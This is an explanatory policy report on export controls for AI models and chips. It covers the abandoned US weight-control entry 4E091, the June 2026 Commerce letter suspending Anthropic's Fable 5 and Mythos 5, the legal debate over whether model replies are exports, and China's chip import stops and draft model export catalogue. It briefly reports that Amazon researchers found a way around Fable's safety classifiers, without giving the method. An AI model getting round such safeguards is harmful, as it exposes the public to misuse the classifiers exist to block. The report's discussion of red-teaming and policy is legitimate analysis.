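BIS argued that advanced models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and strengthen mass surveillance. It also stressed that anyone holding the weights could quickly copy them and send them abroad. A country that can't buy enough chips to train a model might still run one if it gets the finished weights.

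The Trump administration later said that the Diffusion Rule as a whole had "stifled American innovation". A more specific objection to 4E091 is that the number of training operations is a poor guide to what a model can do. Developers commonly estimate training compute at six operations per active weight for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model, which gives:

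6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

This is about a thirtieth of the threshold, though V3 competed with leading American models when it came out. V3's weights are public, so they would have been exempt from 4E091 anyway. But an American company could have trained an equally efficient model, kept it closed and sold the weights abroad without needing a licence under this entry.

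The control would probably have burdened most American developers little, because they already guard their weights and sell access to their models. It would have affected them mainly when they wanted to put copies of the weights in foreign data centres.

BIS never enforced 4E091. The entry was still in the regulations in the summer of 2026, although Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review both describe the Diffusion Rule as already rescinded by then. BIS formally removed the entry on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. An American company can now apparently sell the weights of its best closed model to a civilian buyer in Shanghai without a licence, unless it knows of a forbidden user or use, or BIS has told it by letter that it needs one.

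### The letter that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic, an American AI company, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had stronger safeguards, including *classifiers*, which are smaller AI systems that block risky requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defending against cyberattacks.

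At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the letter required Anthropic to get a licence to export, reexport or transfer either model, or to release it to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The requirement would last until BIS revised or withdrew it. The department also threatened criminal charges in the letter, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

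Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. A billing address in Texas, for example, does not show whether the customer is an American or a Canadian on a work visa. The company therefore switched off both models for everyone that day, although the letter did not restrict use by Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described this as recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company's other models stayed available.

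The shutdown also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for danger, while it was evaluating the two models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

#### What the two sides said

Both sides agree that the dispute began when researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, but they disagree about how much this mattered.

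Rozenshtein summarises the government's version of events, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. In this account, the letter was a last resort after officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and Anthropic refused. Sacks said that the bypass could make Fable work as a cyber weapon and that the company had put its product ahead of safety.

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern and officials had provided only verbal evidence. It called the bypass narrow and said other public models could already do anything dangerous that it exposed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports later tests in which several weaker models, including some from other companies, matched the results in Amazon's report. Neither Anthropic statement describes an earlier request to withdraw Fable.

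Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department (S&P Global, 2026). But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and the improved safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is hard to see how their work supported an emergency shutdown. The government could argue that a very capable model is too risky even with strong safeguards, but it has not publicly made that case in detail.

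#### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that cleared Mythos for a list of trusted organisations, roughly 100 companies and federal agencies according to Quartz (2026). The letter also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as writing that talks with the company had "yielded significant progress".

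Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, citing BIS's evaluation of the risks the models "now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

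Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models, report serious bypasses quickly and provide computing power for joint research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but after less than three weeks of controls, Commerce had obtained commitments that no published regulation required.

#### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Its development team includes Canadians working in Canada, who lost access to Fable. The company says it had a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the letter, arguing that it exceeds Commerce's legal powers, and said it would seek an order suspending enforcement in the meantime.

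It is unclear whether the case, *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, is still active. The government can argue that it became moot on 30 June because no restriction remains to cancel. Legion could reply that Commerce might send another letter at any time and withdraw it before a court can rule. The courts do not appear to have settled the theory behind the letter.

### Did Commerce have the power to send the letter?

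The letter cited a rule on military intelligence and a law on emerging technology. Each gives Commerce some support, but neither clearly allows a requirement covering every foreigner in the world.

#### Military intelligence

Section 744.22 of the EAR allows BIS to require a licence for specific exports that carry an unacceptable risk of diversion to certain countries' military intelligence services. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lists China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia and Venezuela, as well as countries under heavier US restrictions, such as Iran.

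It helps Commerce that the section covers any item subject to the EAR, even one that is not on the control list, and applies to these military intelligence services wherever they operate. It therefore covers a Russian military intelligence officer using a false name in Vienna. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for fearing such users.

It is harder to justify extending the restriction from those users to everyone without US citizenship or permanent residence. The letter did not restrict Americans, so a Russian officer who could pose as an Austrian customer could pose as an American instead. This weakens the case Commerce could argue for a general ban, which is that Anthropic can't tell such an officer from an ordinary Austrian customer. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on this basis "without precedent".

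The section also sets a presumption of denial for licence applications. If BIS had applied it to Legion's Canadian developers, Anthropic would have had little chance of getting a licence for them.

#### Emerging technology

The other basis was the Export Control Reform Act, which requires the Commerce Secretary to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The Act allows "interim controls" and lists a letter to an individual company as an example, so Commerce was right that a letter can be the proper instrument.

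However, the Act applies this power to technology that the government has already identified through an interagency process with a public comment period. Kessler told Congress that the June letter did not go through interagency review and did not need to. That answer may be good for a letter under section 744.22, but it is a poor defense of using this power. Commerce could point out that BIS asked for public comments in 2018 on AI as a possible emerging technology, though that consultation did not lead to a general control on AI models.

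Four members of the House, two from each party, raised this problem in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, contains the letter, which also asks for the evidence of a military-intelligence risk and asks whether officials had evaluated other models by the same standard.

Commerce had a more orderly option in the 0Y521 series, a group of temporary entries that BIS keeps for items it wants to control while it decides on a permanent classification. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use one of these entries to publish the technical features that make a model a concern. Every developer would then know whether its model was covered.

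#### Informational materials

US sanctions law exempts informational materials, such as books, films and news. Congress added this exemption through the Berman Amendment to stop presidents from using sanctions to block the exchange of ideas. The Export Control Reform Act bars the Secretary of Commerce from using the power to control emerging technologies on anything the exemption describes, so the exemption could matter for models, although Harvard Law Review describes it as a limit that export control law lacks.

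Legion argues that Fable and its replies are informational materials. The term fits a written reply better than a file of weights. But the Treasury's sanctions rules exempt only materials that already exist, and a model's reply does not exist until a customer asks for it. The exemption also excludes some items that other export controls cover. Even if Legion won this point, that would not defeat the part of the letter based on section 744.22.

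### Is answering a prompt an export?

Both legal grounds apply only to exports, reexports and transfers. If a customer's conversation with Fable is none of these, neither ground can justify cutting off ordinary users. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border in such a conversation as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

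The table shows how the published rules probably apply to an American developer of a closed model.

| What the developer does | Is it an export? |
|---|---|
| Copies the weights to a server in Germany | Yes, if weights are technology or software |
| Gives the weights to a Canadian engineer in California | Yes if they are technology, no if they count as object code |
| Answers a prompt from a customer in Canada | Probably not, although the June letter treated it as one |
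| Sends a foreign customer unpublished instructions for making a controlled item | Probably yes, even if a model wrote them |
| Sends a foreign customer millions of answers that the customer uses to train another model | Unsettled |

#### The meaning of "release"

Under the EAR, a company releases technology when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or receives the technology in a spoken or written exchange. A Fable user does neither with the model itself, because the user types a question and reads the reply but never sees the weights, architecture or source code.

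BIS's own statements support this reading. Harvard Law Review quotes a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release. BIS also treated remote computing as a service outside the EAR in advisory opinions from 2009 and 2014, and Mayer Brown cites another from 2011. All three opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026.

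Commerce is not strictly bound by these opinions. Under the EAR, companies should not treat an advisory opinion as a determination of whether an item is subject to the rules. But the industry relied on this position for over 15 years, and if Commerce abandoned it in a private letter, a court would probably expect a good explanation.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to items subject to the EAR. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein take the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. Their inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

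Commerce might be able to use a rule on software licence keys to control access to hosted models. Since December 2024, the EAR have treated a licence key like the software it unlocks, so the key needs an export licence if the software does. The code that gives a customer access to a hosted model resembles such a key. But the rule seems to have been written for software that runs on the customer's own machine, and a customer using a hosted model never receives a copy of it.

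Treasury sanctions on Russia cover some cloud-based services. Harvard Law Review thinks Commerce might try to copy this approach but doubts that it can, because the sanctions rest on a different statute. That statute gives the president power over transactions in general, while Commerce has to show an export.

#### Distillation

Commerce's best argument that access transfers the model itself may rest on *distillation*, which means training another model on a model's answers to a very large number of questions. A customer who does this on a large enough scale gets some of what the weights would have provided. Anthropic has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign developers have copied abilities from its models this way.

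Harvard Law Review compares distillation with reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can work backwards from object code to something like the source code, yet the EAR still allow companies to show object code to foreign employees without treating this as a release. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make every conversation with a model a release.

The comparison is limited because the object-code exception applies only to releases inside the United States, and sending object code abroad is still an export. But a Fable customer abroad receives only answers, so Commerce would have to show that the answers contain the technology. That is plausible when a company collects ten million answers to train a competing model, a practice known as distillation, but not when someone wants help with a cover letter. Distillation would therefore be a better reason to limit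 bulk use than to ban foreign users.

#### Replies as technology

Rozenshtein considers a theory that avoids the problem of release. Under this theory, a model's reply might itself be technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as certain hacking tools. The customer receives the reply, so there is no need to show that the model's weights were transferred.

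This is probably the soundest way to apply the existing rules to a chatbot. If an American engineer emails unpublished design details of a controlled machine to a customer in China, that is an export, and it would be odd if the engineer's company could avoid the rule by having a model write the same email. The rule would not cover information that is already public, which excludes much of what models usually output.

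But the theory doesn't fit the June letter. Harvard Law Review points out that the letter named the two models, not particular replies, and did not identify the controlled items that the replies would help anyone make or use. Most requests from Fable's foreign users had nothing to do with such items. To defend a complete ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous replies from the rest, and the two sides disagreed about that.

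Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives an export lawyer's case for the government. The argument is that export rules have long covered intangible technology, and that if officials believe a dangerous ability is leaking abroad, the cautious course is to stop the leak first and settle the technical dispute later. This is a fair defence of acting quickly, but it does not show that a model's reply is an export, and urgency does not widen the legal definition.

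Commerce therefore had a good case for controlling the weights themselves, including copies on foreign servers and access by Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein warns that even this could backfire, because it might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. Commerce's case was weaker for the much larger group who only typed questions, because there the letter went well beyond anything BIS had previously called an export.

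### Can export controls keep AI companies in line?

At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could get the next AI company to come forward voluntarily. He was referring to a 2 June executive order that set up a voluntary system for developers to share new models with the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler answered that companies now knew from the episode that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order.

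In October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, said that export controls were an appropriate way to deal with companies that do not cooperate, according to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026). He cited earlier limits on exporting encryption and said that Anthropic had come under controls within two hours of refusing to pull back its model.

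Some evidence suggests that the threat works. Anthropic complied the same day and did not sue over the letter. On 26 June, another developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. The June letter to Anthropic may have influenced that decision, but the executive order was already in place, so the developer might have done the same without the letter.

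Critics in Congress objected mainly to the method. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the administration increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies instead of public rules for everyone. Pramila Jayapal, another Democrat, worried about ad hoc enforcement. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise BIS's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

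A private letter is faster than a public rule, which might take months, and a dangerous model could do a lot of harm in that time. But a company that first learns of the standard from the letter can't design its safeguards to meet it beforehand. Such letters also make it hard to tell a security decision from a political one. The administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and Rozenshtein notes that the Secretary of Defense publicly celebrated the June controls.

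Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to create a proper framework. An open process would still allow an emergency order, as long as the company could see the evidence and appeal quickly.

*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) makes a more practical objection. The letter left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 available, although that model had also completed a simulated attack on a company's network in a British government test. Controlling one company's product does little for security if its customers can switch to a similar one. This objection would be weaker if the controlled model were far ahead of the others, and an earlier version of Mythos did succeed more often than GPT-5.5 in the same test.

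Export controls are also limited as a safety tool because they restrict foreigners and leave Americans free to use the same model. The June letter stopped domestic misuse only because Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from Americans. If AI companies learn to verify nationality, they could comply with the next letter by cutting off only foreign customers, including harmless ones, while American criminals kept access.

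## What does China control at its own border?

Since 2025, the Chinese government has held back imports of Nvidia chips that the US government was willing to let Chinese companies buy. It also plans to restrict exports of China's most advanced models. It has held back the chips mostly through private instructions to companies, while the proposed model controls appear in a public list.

### Which Nvidia chips has China turned away?

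On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia had said about two weeks earlier that it would resume sales of the chip. According to press reports, officials then advised Chinese companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September, the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a server card that Nvidia had designed for China.

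In October of that year, the Financial Times reported that Chinese customs officers at major ports were checking chip shipments, at first to make sure companies had stopped ordering these two products and later to catch other chips being smuggled in. If the report is right, Chinese customs was helping to enforce the American ban, though for its own reasons.

In January 2026, the same week that the US opened the way for H200 sales, Reuters reported that Chinese customs had told import agents the H200 was not permitted to enter. Later that month, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of H200s for several large internet companies. The first known deliveries came in August.

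Hong Kong is a separate customs territory, so the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting there have reached China under US export rules but have not entered the mainland under Chinese rules. Beijing has not said publicly whether it will let them in.

The import stop is selective, since officials have reportedly allowed in some H200s for training. Chinese companies also probably would not have ordered so many of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 cards if they expected customs to refuse them.

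### What is the legal basis?

The Chinese government does not appear to have published a ban on any of these chips. The Foreign Trade Law allows it to restrict or prohibit imports to protect national security, normally through a public list. When the CAC summoned Nvidia, it cited laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Those laws let it question a supplier, but a summons does not prohibit imports.

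China acted more formally against Micron, an American memory-chip maker. In May 2023 the CAC announced that Micron's products had failed a security review and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. It has announced no such finding against Nvidia.

The state also has direct power over projects it pays for. Reuters reported in November 2025 that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese AI chips, and that those less than 30% complete had to remove foreign ones. A private company such as ByteDance formally has more freedom, but it depends on regulators for many other permissions, so it has good reason to follow their informal advice.

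Informal advice is easy to reverse, and officials can make an exception for one buyer without explaining it to the next. It also leaves Nvidia and the US government little to challenge. World Trade Organization rules generally forbid import bans, with an exception for national security, but a complaint must identify a measure. Chinese companies, however, can't look up the rule before ordering $100 million of servers. Because the advice is informal, most of what outsiders know about the import stops comes from unnamed people.

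### Why refuse chips that are scarce?

Industrial policy is the best-supported explanation for China's import restrictions. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for an "independent and controllable" system of AI hardware and software, according to a timeline in MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*. Huawei needs customers in order to improve its chips, but each company has good reason to prefer Nvidia's. By restricting imports, the state limits every company's access to Nvidia's chips, which few would give up on their own.

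Some Chinese commentators wanted a compromise. In January 2026 the trade site EEFocus argued that China should buy H200s to relieve short-term shortages while continuing to replace imports, according to the summary in ETO's *U.S. takes a cut of H200 sales* (2026). Officials reportedly adopted a similar policy.

Supply from the United States is also unreliable. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes two directions for US policy, a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement of the controls, and says a middle path is more likely. Beijing may also see a bargaining advantage in buying less, since a US threat to stop selling would then have little force.

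The security argument is weaker as it stands, because the CAC has not published evidence of a backdoor in the H20.

China can refuse chips more easily because its developers can manage without them. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes scarcity as "a managed condition rather than a crisis". The labs still want more advanced chips, and one effect of the shortage is that their engineers have to spend time adapting models to Chinese hardware. People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) reports that Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a trillion-parameter model in June that it had trained and run on Chinese chips. This is good evidence that large training runs on domestic hardware are possible, but it gives little indication of what they cost compared with the same runs on H200s.

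### The dual-use regime and rare earths

China has two sets of export rules that matter for AI, and they rest on different laws.

| | Dual-use regime | Technology catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Main law | Export Control Law, in force since December 2020 | Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on technology imports and exports |
| What it covers | Goods, technology and services with civilian and military uses | Technology transferred from inside China to abroad |
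| Who licenses | The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) or an authorised local counterpart | Provincial commerce departments, with science departments reviewing the technology |
| Example related to AI | Rare-earth materials for chip factories | Recommendation algorithms and, in draft, large models |

Under the dual-use regime, customs releases a listed item only after verifying a valid licence, according to Zhongshen, a trade-services site. MOFCOM and the customs administration publish the licensing catalogue, most recently *2026年度《两用物项和技术进出口许可证管理目录》* (2025), and adjust it to the current tariff schedule. An announcement of April 2026 added two fields for controlled goods to the export declaration, one for an identification code and one for details of the control, as a weekly bulletin from Shenzhen's trade promotion centre describes. An officer can therefore see from the form that a shipment may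 need a licence, which is often unclear from the HS code alone.

In October 2025, MOFCOM announced new dual-use controls on rare earths, including those used in making AI chips. These metals go into magnets, polishing materials and other supplies that chip factories use, and China refines most of the world's output. The rule covered certain products made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1% of their value. MOFCOM would decide case by case on applications to use the materials to make or develop logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with 256 or more layers, or the equipment to produce them. It would also review applications for research on AI with potential military uses case by case.

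A $10,000 part made by a Japanese company for a chip factory in Taiwan would fall under the rule if it were on the list and contained at least $10 of Chinese rare earths. The American de minimis rule works in a similar way, but for most destinations the part would need to contain more than $2,500 of controlled US content. The Chinese rule would have given Beijing a say over materials needed by the factories that make accelerators, though it did not cover finished accelerators as such.

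MOFCOM suspended the rule on 7 November 2025, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea. The suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026, and it is unclear whether MOFCOM extended it.

### The technology catalogue and TikTok

Under the second, older regime, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology keep a catalogue that sorts listed technologies into *prohibited*, which nobody may export, and *restricted*, which need a licence. Exporters can send other technology abroad freely, but they have to register the contract. Dual-use technologies go through the export control system instead.

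Getting a licence to export restricted technology takes two steps. The exporter first applies to the provincial commerce department, and the authorities review both the trade and the technology. Until they approve, the exporter may not hold substantive negotiations with a foreign buyer. After signing a contract, the exporter applies for the licence, which it needs to deal with banks, tax offices and customs. This gives the state some control over files sent electronically, because a bank can ask about the payment even if customs never sees the transfer.

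The catalogue became internationally known through TikTok. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell the app's US business. On 28 August, while potential buyers were negotiating, the two ministries added "personalised information push services based on data analysis" to the restricted list. The new entry describes the kind of algorithm that chooses videos for TikTok's users, so a buyer who wanted it would now need Beijing's permission as well as ByteDance's.

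That sale did not go through. When US officials pressed for a sale again in March 2023, MOFCOM said a sale would involve exporting technology and need approval. Under the deal that closed in January 2026, a new US company with Oracle among its investors took over the American service. ByteDance kept just under 20% of the company and licensed the algorithm to it. Court cases in the United States and other obstacles also delayed the deal. Still, the catalogue entry had given Beijing a say in what American buyers could get, and it probably helps explain why ByteDance licensed the algorithm instead of selling it.

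### The draft of October 2026

Beijing was considering export controls on AI models by early July 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). The US Commerce Department had restricted two Anthropic models a month earlier. Later in July, Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that regulators were consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, a Beijing model developer, about limiting transfers abroad.

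The proposal followed on 16 October. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), known as Announcement No. 48, would add 40 technologies to the catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI and are grouped into large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The rest are in biomedicine and solar power. The ministries want to prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict exports of the other 26.

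#### Models, agents and chips

The restricted entry on large models covers weights, source code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) gives the threshold as two trillion parameters (in effect, weights). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes two alternative tests: training with at least 10^26 operations, or ranking in the global top ten. The headline of DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) also points to a ranking test.

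A ranking adjusts as models improve, without anyone revising the list. But companies can find it hard to plan around, because a model that is ninth in October may be fourteenth by March, and its rank can depend on which benchmark officials use.

Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) describes a proposed export ban that includes models that provide services after training on China's "core data". Chinese law defines this as data that bears on national security, vital parts of the economy or other major public interests. The ban would probably cover a model trained on military records but not one trained on public web pages.

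The same article lists high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, such as finding and repairing faults in a power company's network. The ministries would also prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, but would only restrict exports of technology that uses AI to help find software vulnerabilities. Defenders and attackers both need to find vulnerabilities, which may explain the difference.

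The draft also covers hardware know-how. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions design technology for 2.5D and 3D AI chips, which have several pieces of silicon, called dies, placed side by side on a shared base or stacked. Chinese companies that cannot get the most advanced manufacturing can use these techniques to combine several weaker dies into a faster product. The controls generally do not cover products made with the listed technologies, so a finished Huawei accelerator would not need a licence under these entries.

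#### Open models

The draft excludes technology already public through open-source release, academic papers or similar routes. For future releases, the ministry's spokesperson promised an *automatic licence*, which in most cases lets companies export as soon as they file. The licence would also cover several other activities, including building and running a company's own data centres abroad, having chips manufactured abroad and taking part in international standards work.

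A developer of a restricted model would therefore find it easier to release the weights publicly than to sell them to one foreign customer. The government would still learn from the filing what was about to leave the country. The automatic licence presumably does not cover prohibited technology, because nobody can get a licence to export it.

#### Answers and copies

The spokesperson also explained how the draft treats the ways Chinese companies sell AI abroad. The test is whether restricted technology leaves China. The table applies this test to a bank in Jakarta that wants to use a restricted Chinese model.

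| How the bank uses the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Its software sends requests to the developer through an application programming interface (API) | Not an export of the model |
| Its staff use the developer's app, website or hosted software | Not an export of the model |
| Its staff use a light version that runs on their own devices | Not an export of the model |
| The developer installs the full model on the bank's servers | An export that needs a licence |
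| The developer runs the model in its own cloud data centre in Indonesia | An export, but an automatic licence may be available |

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) likewise reports that the proposals cover overseas deployment and exclude API access. Beijing has thus answered in advance the question that the US letter to Anthropic left open. The exemption would let Chinese companies keep selling access to their models, but export law would not stop foreign competitors from training their own models on those models' answers.

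#### The registration duty

Companies already have to do something. Since 16 October, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list has had to register the transaction with MOFCOM first, including exports that had begun but were not complete. The duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It applies when:

- a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad
- a company in China licenses the technology for use abroad
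- the owner or controller of technology in China becomes a foreign entity
- MOFCOM tells a company to register for another reason

The third trigger would cover foreign takeovers, which Beijing had already shown it cared about. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) mentions Meta's blocked purchase of Manus, an AI agent developer founded by Chinese entrepreneurs.

The form asks for the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology, its use and the expected price. Companies have to decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. Registration is not a licence, and the announcement sets out no procedure for refusal. But registrations show the ministry how much trade the final rule would affect and which sales it might want to stop.

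### What has happened since comments closed?

The comment period ended on 15 November. By 5 December the ministries had not published a final catalogue, so the registration duty was still in force and the licensing requirements were not.

Past revisions suggest that Announcement No. 48 will take several months or more to become final. The ministry opened one revision for comment on 2 January 2025 (Geopolitechs, *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*), and the ministries adopted it on 15 July (Zhong, 2025, *New Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted from Export published*). At the same pace, Announcement No. 48 would become final in late April 2027. The revision before that took almost a year. Beijing can move faster if it wants to, and in the meantime it can use the fourth trigger to require registration of exports that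 the other three don't cover.

The draft has not stopped Chinese companies from releasing large models. People's Daily reported on 21 November that Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, had just published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model in the world. It is not publicly known whether Moonshot registered the release.

A Global Times commentary of 12 November contrasted China's openness with American restrictions and said China had not responded to the blockade by building another wall. The draft's treatment of open models supports that description, but the rest of the draft, which had by then been open for comment for nearly four weeks, fits it less well.

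### How the draft compares with the abandoned US control

The closest comparison is 4E091, the entry on model weights that BIS never enforced.

| | China's draft | US entry 4E091 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations, two trillion parameters or a global top-ten rank | 10^26 operations |
| What it covers | Weights, checkpoints and source code | Weights |
| Open models | Outside if already public; automatic licence for new releases | Exempt |
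| Closed models weaker than the best open one | No known exemption | Exempt |
| Copies in a company's own foreign data centre | Automatic licence may be available | Exception for companies from the US and close partners that met security conditions |
| Other foreign buyers | Licence for restricted models, with help for some partner countries | Licence, mostly with a presumption of denial |
| Models trained abroad | Covered only if the technology moves out of China | Covered in some cases if trained on controlled chips |
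| Foreign staff inside the country | Apparently not an export under the catalogue | An export to the employee's country |
| Outright prohibition | Models trained on core data | None |

The partner countries in the Chinese draft are members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body Beijing has promoted. The spokesperson promised them more help with exports needed for training, technology sharing and joint rule-making.

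China's extra thresholds deal with a weakness in the American one, which would have missed efficient models. Most large Chinese models use only a small share of their weights for each piece of text. DeepSeek's V3, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion. A two-trillion-parameter model with the same proportions would use about 110 billion. If its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the figure that People's Daily gives for a Singaporean model built on Alibaba's Qwen, the training compute would be roughly:

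6 × (110 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 2.4 × 10^25 operations

This is about a quarter of 10^26, so the parameter test would cover a model that the American entry would not. Parameter counts are easy to check from the file, but a developer who wants to sell weights abroad can easily avoid the test by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters. Only the ranking or compute test might then cover the model.

### Which Chinese models would it reach?

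The largest known Chinese models are open. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Science and Technology Daily. That is well above the threshold, but its published weights fall under the exclusion for public technology. The same should apply to Kimi K3.1 Pro by the time a final catalogue takes effect. Moonshot could still need a licence to sell its unpublished training code or intermediate checkpoints to a foreign company, because releasing the final weights does not make those public.

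Many other Chinese models are too small for the parameter test. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) describes developers racing to build models of about a trillion parameters, half the proposed limit. These would need a licence only if they met another test and their owners kept the weights private.

The restrictions would therefore fall mainly on large closed models. TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* reported in August that ByteDance was developing a model with several trillion parameters, which would be a clear candidate for restriction if the company keeps it closed. The article puts Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 at 3.5 trillion, so any version with private weights would also exceed the limit. These figures may be unreliable, since the article also wrongly attributes Anthropic's Mythos 5 to OpenAI. Both companies could still sell access to such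 models worldwide, but would need Beijing's permission to install a copy on a foreign customer's servers.

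## Can weights be controlled once they are copied or published?

A government can control model weights while the developer keeps them private. Once anyone can download them, no state has a practical way to get every copy back, and US export rules mostly stop applying to the weights.

### What a border officer would see

At one byte per weight, a model with two trillion weights is a 2-terabyte file, which takes about 27 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit link.

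The largest open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is in the same size range. Moonshot AI published its weights on 5 November 2026. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, puts the model's 2.8 trillion weights at about 5.6 terabytes when stored at 16 bits each, or 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each.

A customs officer who inspects a drive can recognize model weights only if they are unencrypted, because encrypted weights look like random data. Software could compare an unencrypted file with a known copy, but storing the weights at lower precision or training the model a little further changes most of the file. Sending weights over a network looks like any other large encrypted upload, and the sender can split the file into many pieces.

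To control weights, a government has to act on someone it can find, such as the developer, the website that offers the download or the operator of the data centre that stores private weights. It also has to act before copies spread. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers only. Within about a week someone had posted the weights on a file-sharing network, and Meta's takedown requests could not remove the copies people had already made.

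### The exclusion for published information

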